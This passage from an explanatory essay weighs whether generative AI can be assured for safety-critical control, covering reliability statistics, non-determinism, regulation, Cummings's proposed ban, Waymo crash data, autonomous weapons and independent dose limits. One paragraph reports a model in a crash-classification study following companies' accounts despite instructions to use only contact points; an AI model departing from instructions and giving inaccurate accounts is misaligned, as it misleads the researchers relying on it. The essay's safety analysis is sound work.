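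A second method is redundancy. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails with probability p on a given decision and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability of about 3p². For p of one in a million and one decision per second, Butler and Finelli calculate a failure probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without assuming independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

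In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. The same effect limits the benefit of voting among language models, which tend to make the same mistakes.

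A short test wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A one-year test would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed that the versions failed independently would estimate one system failure in about 33 million hours, but the true rate would be over 300 times higher.

A developer's past successes add less confidence than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has produced n successful systems out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has an 8% chance of falling short. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident rates have often turned out to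 be wrong.

Mathematical proof can cover every input, but it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings. The proof for the Vosti serving program, for instance, assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. A proof that a pump follows its specification wouldn't help if the specification had the wrong pressure limit.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than any one of them alone, but that in some applications the result is still several orders of magnitude short of what is required. In 2011, they denied having set a single numerical limit for all software, since the achievable level depends on the system and the evidence. They also noted that requirements had become stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system with no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on demand, compared with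 one in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

### What a neural network lacks

These limits apply as much to deterministic software, including the software that already flies aircraft, as they do to AI. Confidence in that software before it enters service therefore depends largely on its design. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping designs simple and changing trusted ones in small steps. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should design a life-critical system from the start so that they can analyse and verify it.

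A readable design also makes each test more informative. Suppose a program prescribes 10 milligrams per kilogram of a child's weight, capped at 500 milligrams. An engineer can see that it uses the same formula for every weight up to 50 kilograms, so a few tests on each side of the cap, plus checks on unusual inputs such as a missing weight, represent thousands of others. A language model might answer correctly for 12 and 14 kilograms but not for 13, and nobody can rule this out by reading its parameters.

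Structural coverage loses most of its value too. The program that runs a neural network consists mainly of matrix multiplications, and almost any input executes nearly all of them. A single prompt could therefore give close to full statement coverage, but what the model has learned is stored in its weights, which coverage tools don't examine.

Tracing has the same problem, because developers can't point to the part of the network that implements "never exceed 500 milligrams". EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, acknowledges that it may be difficult to fully describe the behaviour of learned systems using the step-by-step breakdown of requirements that developers use for conventional systems.

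Timing is less of an obstacle. A reasoning model's answers to the same question can differ in length by thousands of tokens, but an operator can stop the model at a set token limit. The system then needs a safe response for when the model is stopped before it finishes its answer.

It is also harder to limit the effects of a small change to a trusted model than to trusted conventional software. When engineers change one line of a pump's code, they can often show which functions the change can't affect. Further training may adjust any of a model's weights, and therefore its behaviour on cases unrelated to the reason for the change. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad fix could do unbounded harm, so confidence has to come from new testing. The hospital would have little reason to count its 3 million clean tests as evidence for the next version of the model.

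*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for agents in power grids, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks. The paper presents it as a path towards something like the graded certification used for aircraft and cars, which agentic AI does not yet have.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that the practices in conventional safety standards make failures rarer, and no agreement about what meeting a given SIL shows about a system's reliability. Even so, an inspector can search the pump's code for a line that would let it overdose a patient, whereas an inspector of a language model has to rely much more on samples of its behaviour.

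### What non-determinism adds

Random output doesn't change the 3/n rule. In a statistical test, each input is a fresh draw from the cases the system will meet, and one run per input is enough even if a second run might give a different answer. The settings and server load have to match those in actual use. A language model that samples its tokens would need the same 3 billion hours of testing as a pump.

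Non-determinism requires extra test runs when engineers test particular cases. Suppose the dosing model must reduce the dose for a child with failing kidneys. If the model is deterministic, one passing run shows that it handles that exact input correctly for as long as nothing in the set-up changes. If its output varies, the 3/n rule applies to that single input, and the hospital needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate on it is below 0.1%. A set of 10,000 such cases would take about 30 million runs instead of 10,000. Pass^k, described earlier, measures the same kind of consistency, but with far fewer runs.

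Non-determinism also makes test results harder to interpret after a change. Suppose each of 500 tests independently passes 99.5% of the time. Even if nothing has changed, all 500 will pass together only about 8% of the time, so a failed test no longer shows that the latest change broke something. Rerunning failed tests and accepting any that pass can hide real faults. With up to three attempts, a fault that appears in half of all runs would get through 87.5% of the time. It is better to fix the number of runs beforehand and compare failure rates before and after the change.

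Confirming a repair also takes longer. If a fault appeared in 2% of runs, engineers would need 149 clean runs after the repair to be 95% confident that its rate had fallen below 2%. If the fault had appeared in every run, one clean run would be enough.

After an overdose, investigators may be unable to make the model repeat a rare error, for the same reason that testers can miss one. Without another example, it is hard to tell whether the model, a late laboratory result or a mistake in the request caused the overdose.

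Ghosh and colleagues write that non-deterministic decisions make agents fundamentally harder to predict and test than traditional deterministic systems. Non-determinism does make particular cases harder to test, but it doesn't make the overall failure rate harder to estimate statistically.

Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, argues that a model for safety-critical use must at least be accurate and always give the same output for the same input. The second condition is stricter than safety requires, because differently worded answers can all be correct. Testing requires the same verdict each time, which a design can achieve by keeping every output within safe limits.

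Operators can also avoid much of the extra work that non-determinism creates. If they use batch-invariant kernels, fix the seeds and record everything each tool returns, one run is again enough for each test case, and investigators can replay the overdose. The system runs slower as a result, which may be acceptable in a hospital. However, each run still shows only how the system responds to that exact wording.

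### What the law requires

Much of what regulators have published about generative models is advice. The binding rules are often older and apply to a product whatever technology it uses. A new flight control system has to meet the airworthiness requirements whether or not it contains a neural network.

The EU AI Act is the main binding law written specifically for AI. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.

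The article sets no target failure rates and doesn't require identical output. A model that sampled its answers could comply if its accuracy stayed at the declared level, so the difficulty will be deciding what level is appropriate.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

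The AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation law instead of applying all its duties to aircraft directly. In November 2025, EASA responded with NPA 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that is still a proposal and not binding. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

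In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that diagnoses or treats patients as a medical device. Since 2016, the law has excluded some software that only supports health professionals. One condition is that the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software. The dosing model's explanations tend to fit whatever dose it has chosen, so they probably would not give a nurse a real basis for review.

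### What regulators and standards bodies advise

The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, from January 2025, recommends what developers should submit about a product's data, performance and later changes. In November 2024, the agency asked an advisory committee how it should evaluate generative AI devices before and after they go on sale.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical processes, such as those in a waterworks or a power station. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. The advice is not a legal ban, and it allows AI in other roles,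 such as analysing maintenance data.

Nuclear regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada took a more general approach in their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which relates the care an AI system needs to how serious its failure would be and how much autonomy it has. The paper doesn't change the licensing rules, so a reactor's protection system still has to meet its existing targets.

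For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the approach of ISO 26262 to AI. Developers who follow it must specify the safety properties an AI component needs, manage its training data as carefully as its design, and build an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification is voluntary and applies to AI components in general, so it has no separate process for generative models.

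The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This advice covers only one use of AI and long predates today's language models.

EASA's guidance gives the most detail about what a learned system may do. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would initially accept no machine learning components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. For systems that learn from unlabelled data, it would accept only level D. It explained that there were not yet convincing ways to meet some of its objectives, and it left language models to later editions.

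A draft of the next edition followed in June 2026. According to EASA's announcement (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules) and systems that act with little or no human involvement. The announcement doesn't mention language models, though EASA planned to discuss them at a conference in September.

Airlines are looking at language models for support work. At a 2025 event, the Lufthansa Group told EASA about a troubleshooting assistant based on one. In its 2026 summary, EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Otherwise, if people rely on its outputs in safety-related work, developers should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Under this approach, the hospital's dosing model could go without formal qualification only if the pharmacist worked out each dose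 separately. EASA cautions that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

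## The argument for keeping generative AI out of safety-critical control, and the replies

Regulators have mostly advised against generative AI in critical roles or postponed the question. Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, wants them to ban it from those roles. Her paper is mainly about weapons. She wrote it soon after the defence company Anduril announced that it would work with OpenAI to detect and respond to aerial threats.

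She doesn't number her premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system whose failure could injure or kill people must behave reliably and predictably.
2. Generative AI is non-deterministic, and it hallucinates at times that nobody can predict.
3. It cannot reliably reason about space or check its own work.
4. Human supervisors cannot catch its errors in time, especially in combat.

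Cummings concludes that governments and other organisations should ban generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon, and that other safety-critical systems should not use it either. The ban would last until researchers can reliably predict hallucinations and developers have realistic places to test.

The ban is very wide. For weapons, it includes tools that only assist a human operator, and her definition of safety-critical includes systems that harm people indirectly. The hospital would probably have to give up its dosing model even if a pharmacist checked every dose.

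### Four levels of reasoning

Cummings sorts the reasoning that an autonomous system needs into four levels, each of which builds on the ones below it.

| Level | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Automatic control of movement | Keeping a drone in balanced flight |
| Rule | Following stored procedures | Staying inside an area and taking pictures |
| Knowledge | Making a plan when no rule fits | Escaping from an aircraft that comes too close |
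| Expertise | Judgement with many unknowns and no obvious solution | Deciding whether a factory is a legitimate target |

The third example comes from 2023, when a Russian jet flew very close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for this, and time delays kept its remote supervisors from stepping in, so the US Air Force lost it. The last example comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when the US bombed an Iraqi plant as a biological weapons facility. A sign in English outside the plant identified it as a baby milk factory, but the US called the sign a ruse. People still argue about whether the plant was a legitimate target.

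According to Cummings, conventional automation and older kinds of machine learning handle tasks based on skills and rules well, but no drone can yet handle tasks that require knowledge or expertise without human help. She worries that developers mistake a language model's fluent explanations for knowledge and expertise, and use the model as a ready-made controller for a machine.

She offers no test for deciding which level a system has reached. Some current models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, which looks a lot like her third level. But she wants this reasoning to be dependable, and a good score in a game where the only penalty for a mistake is lost points doesn't show that it is.

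### The chart of determinism and danger

Cummings also places AI systems on a chart with two axes. The horizontal axis is non-determinism, meaning how likely a system is to give a different answer to the same input. The vertical axis is safety-criticality, meaning how likely a malfunction is to severely injure or kill someone. She marks the lower half as negligible risk, the upper left as moderate and the upper right as significant.

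Robot vacuum cleaners are along the bottom because they can do little harm, whether they follow a regular path or change direction with no apparent logic. Software that judges people's moods spans the middle, since it could do anything from commenting on the tone of an email to running a therapy chatbot. Self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft are near the top right corner, and only generative AI in weapons is above them.

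She describes risk as the likelihood of a hazardous outcome combined with its consequences, but the chart has no axis for how often a system fails and uses non-determinism instead. This can put systems in the wrong order. Suppose a conventional dosing program has the wrong formula for very small babies, who make up 5% of patients, while a language model words its answers differently each time but gives a wrong dose only once in 1,000 prescriptions. The program gets 50 in 1,000 wrong, yet the chart puts it on the safer side.

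One of Cummings's own examples, a vacuum cleaner that follows a random path, is also a counterexample. She notes that it still cleans every inch of the floor, so the result is the same even though the route varies. She does mention that the axis could instead use quantitative estimates of uncertainty, which would bring the chart closer to measuring risk.

### The evidence from self-driving cars

There is no public data on generative AI in weapons, so Cummings turns to self-driving cars. The cars use neural networks to convert sensor data into steering and braking. She accepts that they don't contain generative AI, "at least for now", so they can only serve as an analogy.

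In March 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. Cummings writes that people had thought such a crash nearly impossible for a car with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The sensors detected the bus, but it was articulated, with two rigid parts joined by a flexible section, and the software effectively filtered out the rear part.

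Cummings attributes about 10% of the crashes in the federal data to missed objects like this, and about twice as many to phantom braking, in which a car detects something that isn't there and brakes hard, and the vehicle behind runs into it. She calls these false detections hallucinations, and says there is no agreement on why they happen or how to prevent them. Possible causes include shadows, low sun and partly hidden objects.

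In other cases, the cars could not handle the situation. When a large truck reversed to make a tight turn, several cars did not back up, and the truck hit them. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Because of problems like these, companies run remote centres where people watch the cars and help when they get stuck. Cummings writes that no truly self-driving car exists, since all of them need human oversight.

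The bus collision was a perception error, and nothing in her account suggests that variable output caused it, so it doesn't support the case against non-determinism. If the software misread articulated buses in general, a deterministic car would have hit the bus every time.

Her percentages are also shares of crashes, so they show what kinds of crash occur but not how often. If a careful driver has one crash in 20 years, because of an object they didn't see, missed objects account for 100% of that driver's crashes. To find out whether driverless cars are dangerous, you also need to know how far they drive.

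### Crash records published since then

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, publishes its mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses that mileage to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body.

Crash counts for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare directly. Federal rules required driverless-car companies to report even trivial contact, such as a scraped undercarriage, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the reports on 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which drove about 50 million miles in total.

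| Crashes | Number for Waymo | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75% lower) |
| With non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89% lower) |
| Ran into the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |
| Vehicle behind ran into it | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |
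| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower (60% to 94% lower) |

If phantom braking made these cars much more dangerous, other drivers should run into them unusually often. The fourth row shows no sign of this, although 13 crashes are too few to rule out a rate slightly above that of human drivers. Waymo's more recent data also show fewer rear-end crashes, though the improvement is smaller than for other kinds of crash. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page lists 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 169 over the same distance. For crashes with injuries at intersections, it lists 15, where human drivers would have had 404. Phantom braking may well cause some of the remaining rear-end crashes, but the total is still lower than human drivers would have had.

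Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined reports from every company, including those that don't publish mileage. In rear-end crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Jang acknowledges that the comparison would make driverless cars look safer than they are if their abrupt braking led others to hit them more often.

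Jang used a generative model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the crash reports into types, but did not rely on it to decide which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, and the model agreed in only seven of them. The companies write these reports, and the model tended to follow their version of events even though Jang had instructed it to use only the points of contact.

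### How far the records can be trusted

Waymo's own totals are larger and more favourable than those of Teoh and colleagues. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. The company adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones, using an uncertain national estimate that roughly one in three goes unreported.

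According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average American car, which may be old, mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data suggest that newer safety features explain little of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among drivers in general. Compared with newer cars with driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

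Empty cars are a bigger problem for the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. In Jang's sample of more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of crashes involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about two fifths of the difference in how often a crash injured someone, though they don't affect the number of crashes.

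The results also vary by place. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, it was about the same. The study excluded freeways because the driverless cars didn't use them. The human crash rate also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a sober, alert driver would be a harder standard to beat.

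Fatal crashes are too rare for the study to show much about whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but at the human rate of one fatal crash involvement per 45 million miles, only about one would have been expected.

Waymo's results can't be extended to other companies. Cruise never published enough mileage for a comparison, and it stopped driverless service in October 2023 after the pedestrian accident. Waymo also uses remote assistance, so its record doesn't show how neural networks drive entirely alone. Infobae also reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks safety dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures and traffic jams.

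Even so, an independent study, insurance claims and the company's own data all indicate that Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers. Cummings's examples show that driverless cars fail in strange ways, but not that they are more dangerous than the drivers they replace.

### Does safety require determinism?

As noted earlier, Cummings is wrong that a neural network gives a different output every time it runs. Her conclusion can still hold, because she would end the moratorium once people can predict hallucinations and does not require identical outputs.

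Determinism alone doesn't make a system safe. The conventional program with the wrong formula for small babies is deterministic, but its error would reach every hospital that installed it. Joshi and colleagues add that forcing a model to give one fixed answer can keep testers from seeing its rarer failures.

Determinism isn't necessary for safety either. Engineers build safe structures from parts that vary in strength. Suppose a factory's bolts break under an average load of 1,000 kilograms, with a standard deviation of 50, and their strengths follow a bell curve. If an engineer never puts more than 750 kilograms on a bolt, only about one in 3.5 million will be too weak. Hospitals likewise manage day-to-day variation in nurses' performance with training, checklists and second checks.

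The comparison with bolts has limits. An engineer can measure how much bolts vary, and the next batch will probably vary by about the same amount. A slightly weak bolt also breaks at a slightly lower load, while a slightly different prompt can change a dose by a factor of ten. Nurses' mistakes are at least partly independent. Two nurses are unlikely to share the same false belief about an antibiotic, but if a model has learned a false claim about one, every copy of that model contains the same error, which could harm patients in a hundred hospitals before anyone notices.

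Driving is also unusually easy to assess statistically. At an average of 25 miles per hour, one fatal crash per 45 million miles is one per 1.8 million hours or so. The target for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system is one per billion hours, which is more than 500 times stricter. Waymo's 271 million miles are about 11 million hours at that speed. That is enough to compare its cars with human drivers, but far too little to show that an aircraft system meets its target.

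So Cummings's first premise is right if "predictable" means that a system stays within known limits or fails at a known, acceptable rate, but not if it means that the output must be identical. Waymo's cars meet the weaker standard reasonably well for crashes on city streets. A language model controlling treatment would need its own record, because a good record for one neural network is no evidence about another with a different task.

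### Hallucinations, and evidence about GPT-4

Cummings quotes hallucination rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing, 58% for ChatGPT 4 in legal analysis, and 33% to 79% for what were then OpenAI's latest models. The wide range suggests that the rate depends heavily on the task, so none of these figures would help the hospital estimate how often its dosing model hallucinates. Current models still make many errors, though. Even the best result on the simulated medical records described earlier had a failure rate of more than a quarter.

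Her claim that nobody can reliably predict the errors is better supported. Disagreement between runs and low token probabilities give some warning, but both miss mistakes that a model repeats across runs with high token probabilities.

Her condition for ending the moratorium needs a numerical threshold, though. Suppose a model hallucinates in 1% of its answers, and a detector flags 90% of these. One answer in 1,000 is then an undetected hallucination. That error rate might improve on a hospital's existing procedure, but it would be far too high for an aircraft's flight controls. Cummings doesn't specify how good the prediction has to be, so developers and regulators could disagree indefinitely about whether it is good enough.

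She does give a useful example of what prediction might look like. If engineers learned that false detections were more common in tunnels because of shadows, they could fit brighter headlights. They would only need to know which conditions make errors likely, without forecasting each error.

Most of her evidence on reasoning concerns GPT-4 and is out of date. She cites one study in which GPT-4 produced a successful plan in about 12% of attempts, and another in which it got questions about driving in Australia wrong because it didn't account for driving on the left. Newer models can almost always plan routes on small grids, but they still misjudge most distances in real rooms. The premise about spatial reasoning therefore holds for robots, vehicles and weapons that would depend on a model's own estimates. It has little relevance to a dosing model, which doesn't need to judge distances.

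The self-checking experiments described earlier don't completely support either side of the dispute that Cummings mentions. Models' checks are somewhat informative, but they pass far too many wrong answers to be the only protection patients have against errors.

### Can supervisors step in?

Cummings argues that a system that produces many false outputs overloads the people monitoring it. Under time pressure, they stop evaluating its recommendations and simply follow them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

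For example, suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each drone sends one recommendation a minute. The operator has three seconds for each recommendation. If a proper check takes 15 seconds, the operator can properly check only four of the 20 each minute.

Reducing the error rate doesn't automatically solve this. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the IIHS warns that drivers who have to supervise partly automated cars lose focus because the task is monotonous, and that many trust the system too much. A supervisor who hasn't seen an error in three months may be no better prepared for the next error than one who sees 50 an hour.

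But the premise depends on the time available. The hospital's pharmacist can take several minutes over an unusual prescription, and a Waymo car that can't handle a situation can often stop and wait for help, but a missile in flight can't stop. The argument is strong for weapons and for vehicles at speed, and much weaker for decisions that can wait.

### What a ban would cost

Keeping a system out of use is cautious only if the alternative is safer. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. By Waymo's own estimate, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes by June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If regulators had kept neural networks out of cars until someone could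 predict phantom braking, most of the crashes Waymo avoided would presumably have happened.

This doesn't mean that every ban leads to more deaths. Waymo could show a benefit because people drive billions of miles a year and the police record their crashes. Where nobody has measured how well the current system works, claims that AI would improve on it are guesses. Before a hospital could argue that AI would make prescribing safer, it would have to find out how often its staff prescribe the wrong dose.

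Cummings herself raises the objection that is hardest for her to answer. She writes that neural networks can't mature without exposure to the real world, and that simulation alone would probably never be enough for generative AI in weapons. For example, nobody knew how common phantom braking was until self-driving cars were on public roads. Her moratorium therefore makes it harder to get the knowledge needed to end it.

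In a more recent example, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a report in an Arizona newspaper. Federal data listed no Waymo incidents at freeway construction sites in Phoenix, so in that city, at least, the company acted before the problem led to a reported crash. Waymo had also expanded gradually, from about 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.

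Cummings proposes a national research programme on hallucinations and a new science of testing and certification, with physical test ranges for trying systems in realistic but controlled conditions. She points out that military drones were developed for 30 years before their first deployment in 1995, while generative AI went from early research to a commercial product in about six years.

Test ranges would help with failures that engineers can imagine and stage. They would be less useful for rare failures, because a range can't reproduce the variety of conditions found over millions of miles of city driving. Some systems could also go through an intermediate step that Cummings doesn't discuss. The hospital could run its dosing model on real patients' records without showing anyone the answers, and later compare them with what the pharmacists prescribed. This would test the model on real cases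 without putting patients at risk, though it wouldn't show how staff behave once they begin to rely on it.

### A long road instead of a ban

Rob Alexander, a senior lecturer at the University of York who works on the safety of autonomous systems, takes a view close to Cummings's but doesn't call for a prohibition. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026), he writes that using generative AI to control medical treatment or turn spoken instructions into a car's movements could be "extremely dangerous", because safe behaviour would depend on a technology with almost none of the guarantees that safety-critical software relies on.

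Alexander would allow such uses eventually, after laboratory research, cross-industry standards and purpose-built methods of safety analysis. He writes that the road "will be, and should be, long". For the next few years, both he and Cummings would advise a developer against putting a language model in charge of a ventilator. They differ more on indirect uses. Alexander accepts that organisations may use generative AI to summarise medical investigations, provided they anticipate likely failures, guard against them and monitor what happens, but Cummings puts medical transcription in her high-risk zone.

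Alexander also warns that using generative AI for hazard analysis, rather than direct control, could leave engineers with a poorer understanding of their own machine, even if their documents improve. A model might produce a list of hazards for a new infusion pump that looks perfectly good. But he thinks the value of such an analysis lies mostly in what engineers learn about the pump while doing it, and nobody can judge that by reading the finished list.

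The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026) agrees with Cummings that generative AI is highly unsuitable for weapons because it lacks reliable reasoning, spatial awareness and self-verification. But it recommends rigorous governance and testing "rather than outright bans", partly because AI has so many civilian uses.

That reason is weak, since a ban on generative AI in weapons needn't affect translation or customer service. A better reason to prefer testing is that it can separate good systems from bad ones. Cruise and Waymo both used neural networks to drive in San Francisco, and a rule that allowed or banned both would have been wrong for at least one of them. But testing works only if the tester is independent and can refuse approval.

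### Weapons

The replies to Cummings are weakest for weapons. No records like police crash reports show how often soldiers hit the wrong target under comparable conditions, so a claim that AI would do better is very hard to check. Each war also differs from the last, so past performance is a poor guide. Learning through real use would expose people to the weapon's early errors, which Cummings argues would probably violate international agreements and basic human rights.

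International law makes unpredictability especially important in autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without a human approving each strike, though they don't have to contain AI. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Yet the laws of war require parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them.

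A weapon can be unpredictable in this way even if it is deterministic. A landmine is close to deterministic, since it explodes whenever something heavy enough presses on it, but whoever buries it can't know whether that will be a soldier or a child. Making an AI weapon's arithmetic repeatable wouldn't solve this problem.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. At a Geneva conference in November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the forum decides by consensus, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the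 United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules.

At least one major developer agrees with Cummings about current systems. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He refused to let the Pentagon use Claude models for such weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. He gave no failure rates, so his statement is expert opinion, but it carries some weight because Anthropic stood to lose government business by making it.

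Amodei's position is much narrower than Cummings's. He supports partly autonomous weapons, thinks fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. The armed forces already use Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Some of that work could fall under Cummings's ban, which covers anything that guides or directs a weapon.

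The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" of the models it buys. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the White House ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's tools. In late March a federal judge temporarily blocked both measures, and the government said it would appeal, according to Defense One (2026). The dispute was largely about who decides how the military uses a model, and it produced no evidence that the models were reliable enough.

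Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued mainly that the United States has to stay ahead of its competitors in AI. At a Senate hearing in April, he included targeting among the uses of AI where it has to lead (Good Morning America, 2026). The Pentagon has asked to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. A speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* warned that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was designed for.

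An enemy's progress may be a reason to accept more risk, but it doesn't make a model better at telling a truck from a tank. If a weapon misidentifies targets, fielding it sooner could also harm the side that uses it.

The independent testing that might settle this dispute is getting harder to do. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, according to an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The article concludes that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required.

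Congress may supply some of the missing data. A Senate committee has approved text that would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The text would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The repository would resemble the federal crash reports that both Cummings and her critics rely on. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would also need to know how often the military had used each system, the equivalent of the mileage that most driverless-car companies still don't publish.

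## Safeguards that do not rely on the model's own judgement

A hospital that accepts much of Cummings's case can still use a language model to make proposals, while relying on a simpler system for safety.

For example, the hospital might use a model to propose rates for the infusion pumps in its children's intensive care unit, based on each child's chart, including the nurses' notes. The drug is a strong painkiller that slows a child's breathing if the dose is too high. In this invented case, the hospital permits 10 to 40 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per hour, so a girl who weighs 12 kilograms can get at most 480 micrograms an hour. The right rate for her today is 300 micrograms an hour, or 25 per kilogram.

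A program of a few lines can enforce the limits. It divides the proposed rate by the weight in the girl's record and rejects any result outside the range. The table shows how it would handle six mistakes.

| Mistake | Proposed rate (micrograms per hour) | Dose per kilogram, as calculated | True dose per kilogram | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model adds a zero | 3,000 | 250 | 250 | Refused |
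| The rate is for another child, who weighs 30 kg | 750 | 63 | 63 | Refused |
| The rate is for another child, who weighs 14 kg | 350 | 29 | 29 | Passed |
| Her record says 21 kg | 525 | 25 | 44 | Passed |
| The syringe is twice as strong as the pump's setting | 300 | 25 | 50 | Passed |
| The model overlooks a note that she is hard to wake | 420 | 35 | 35 | Passed |

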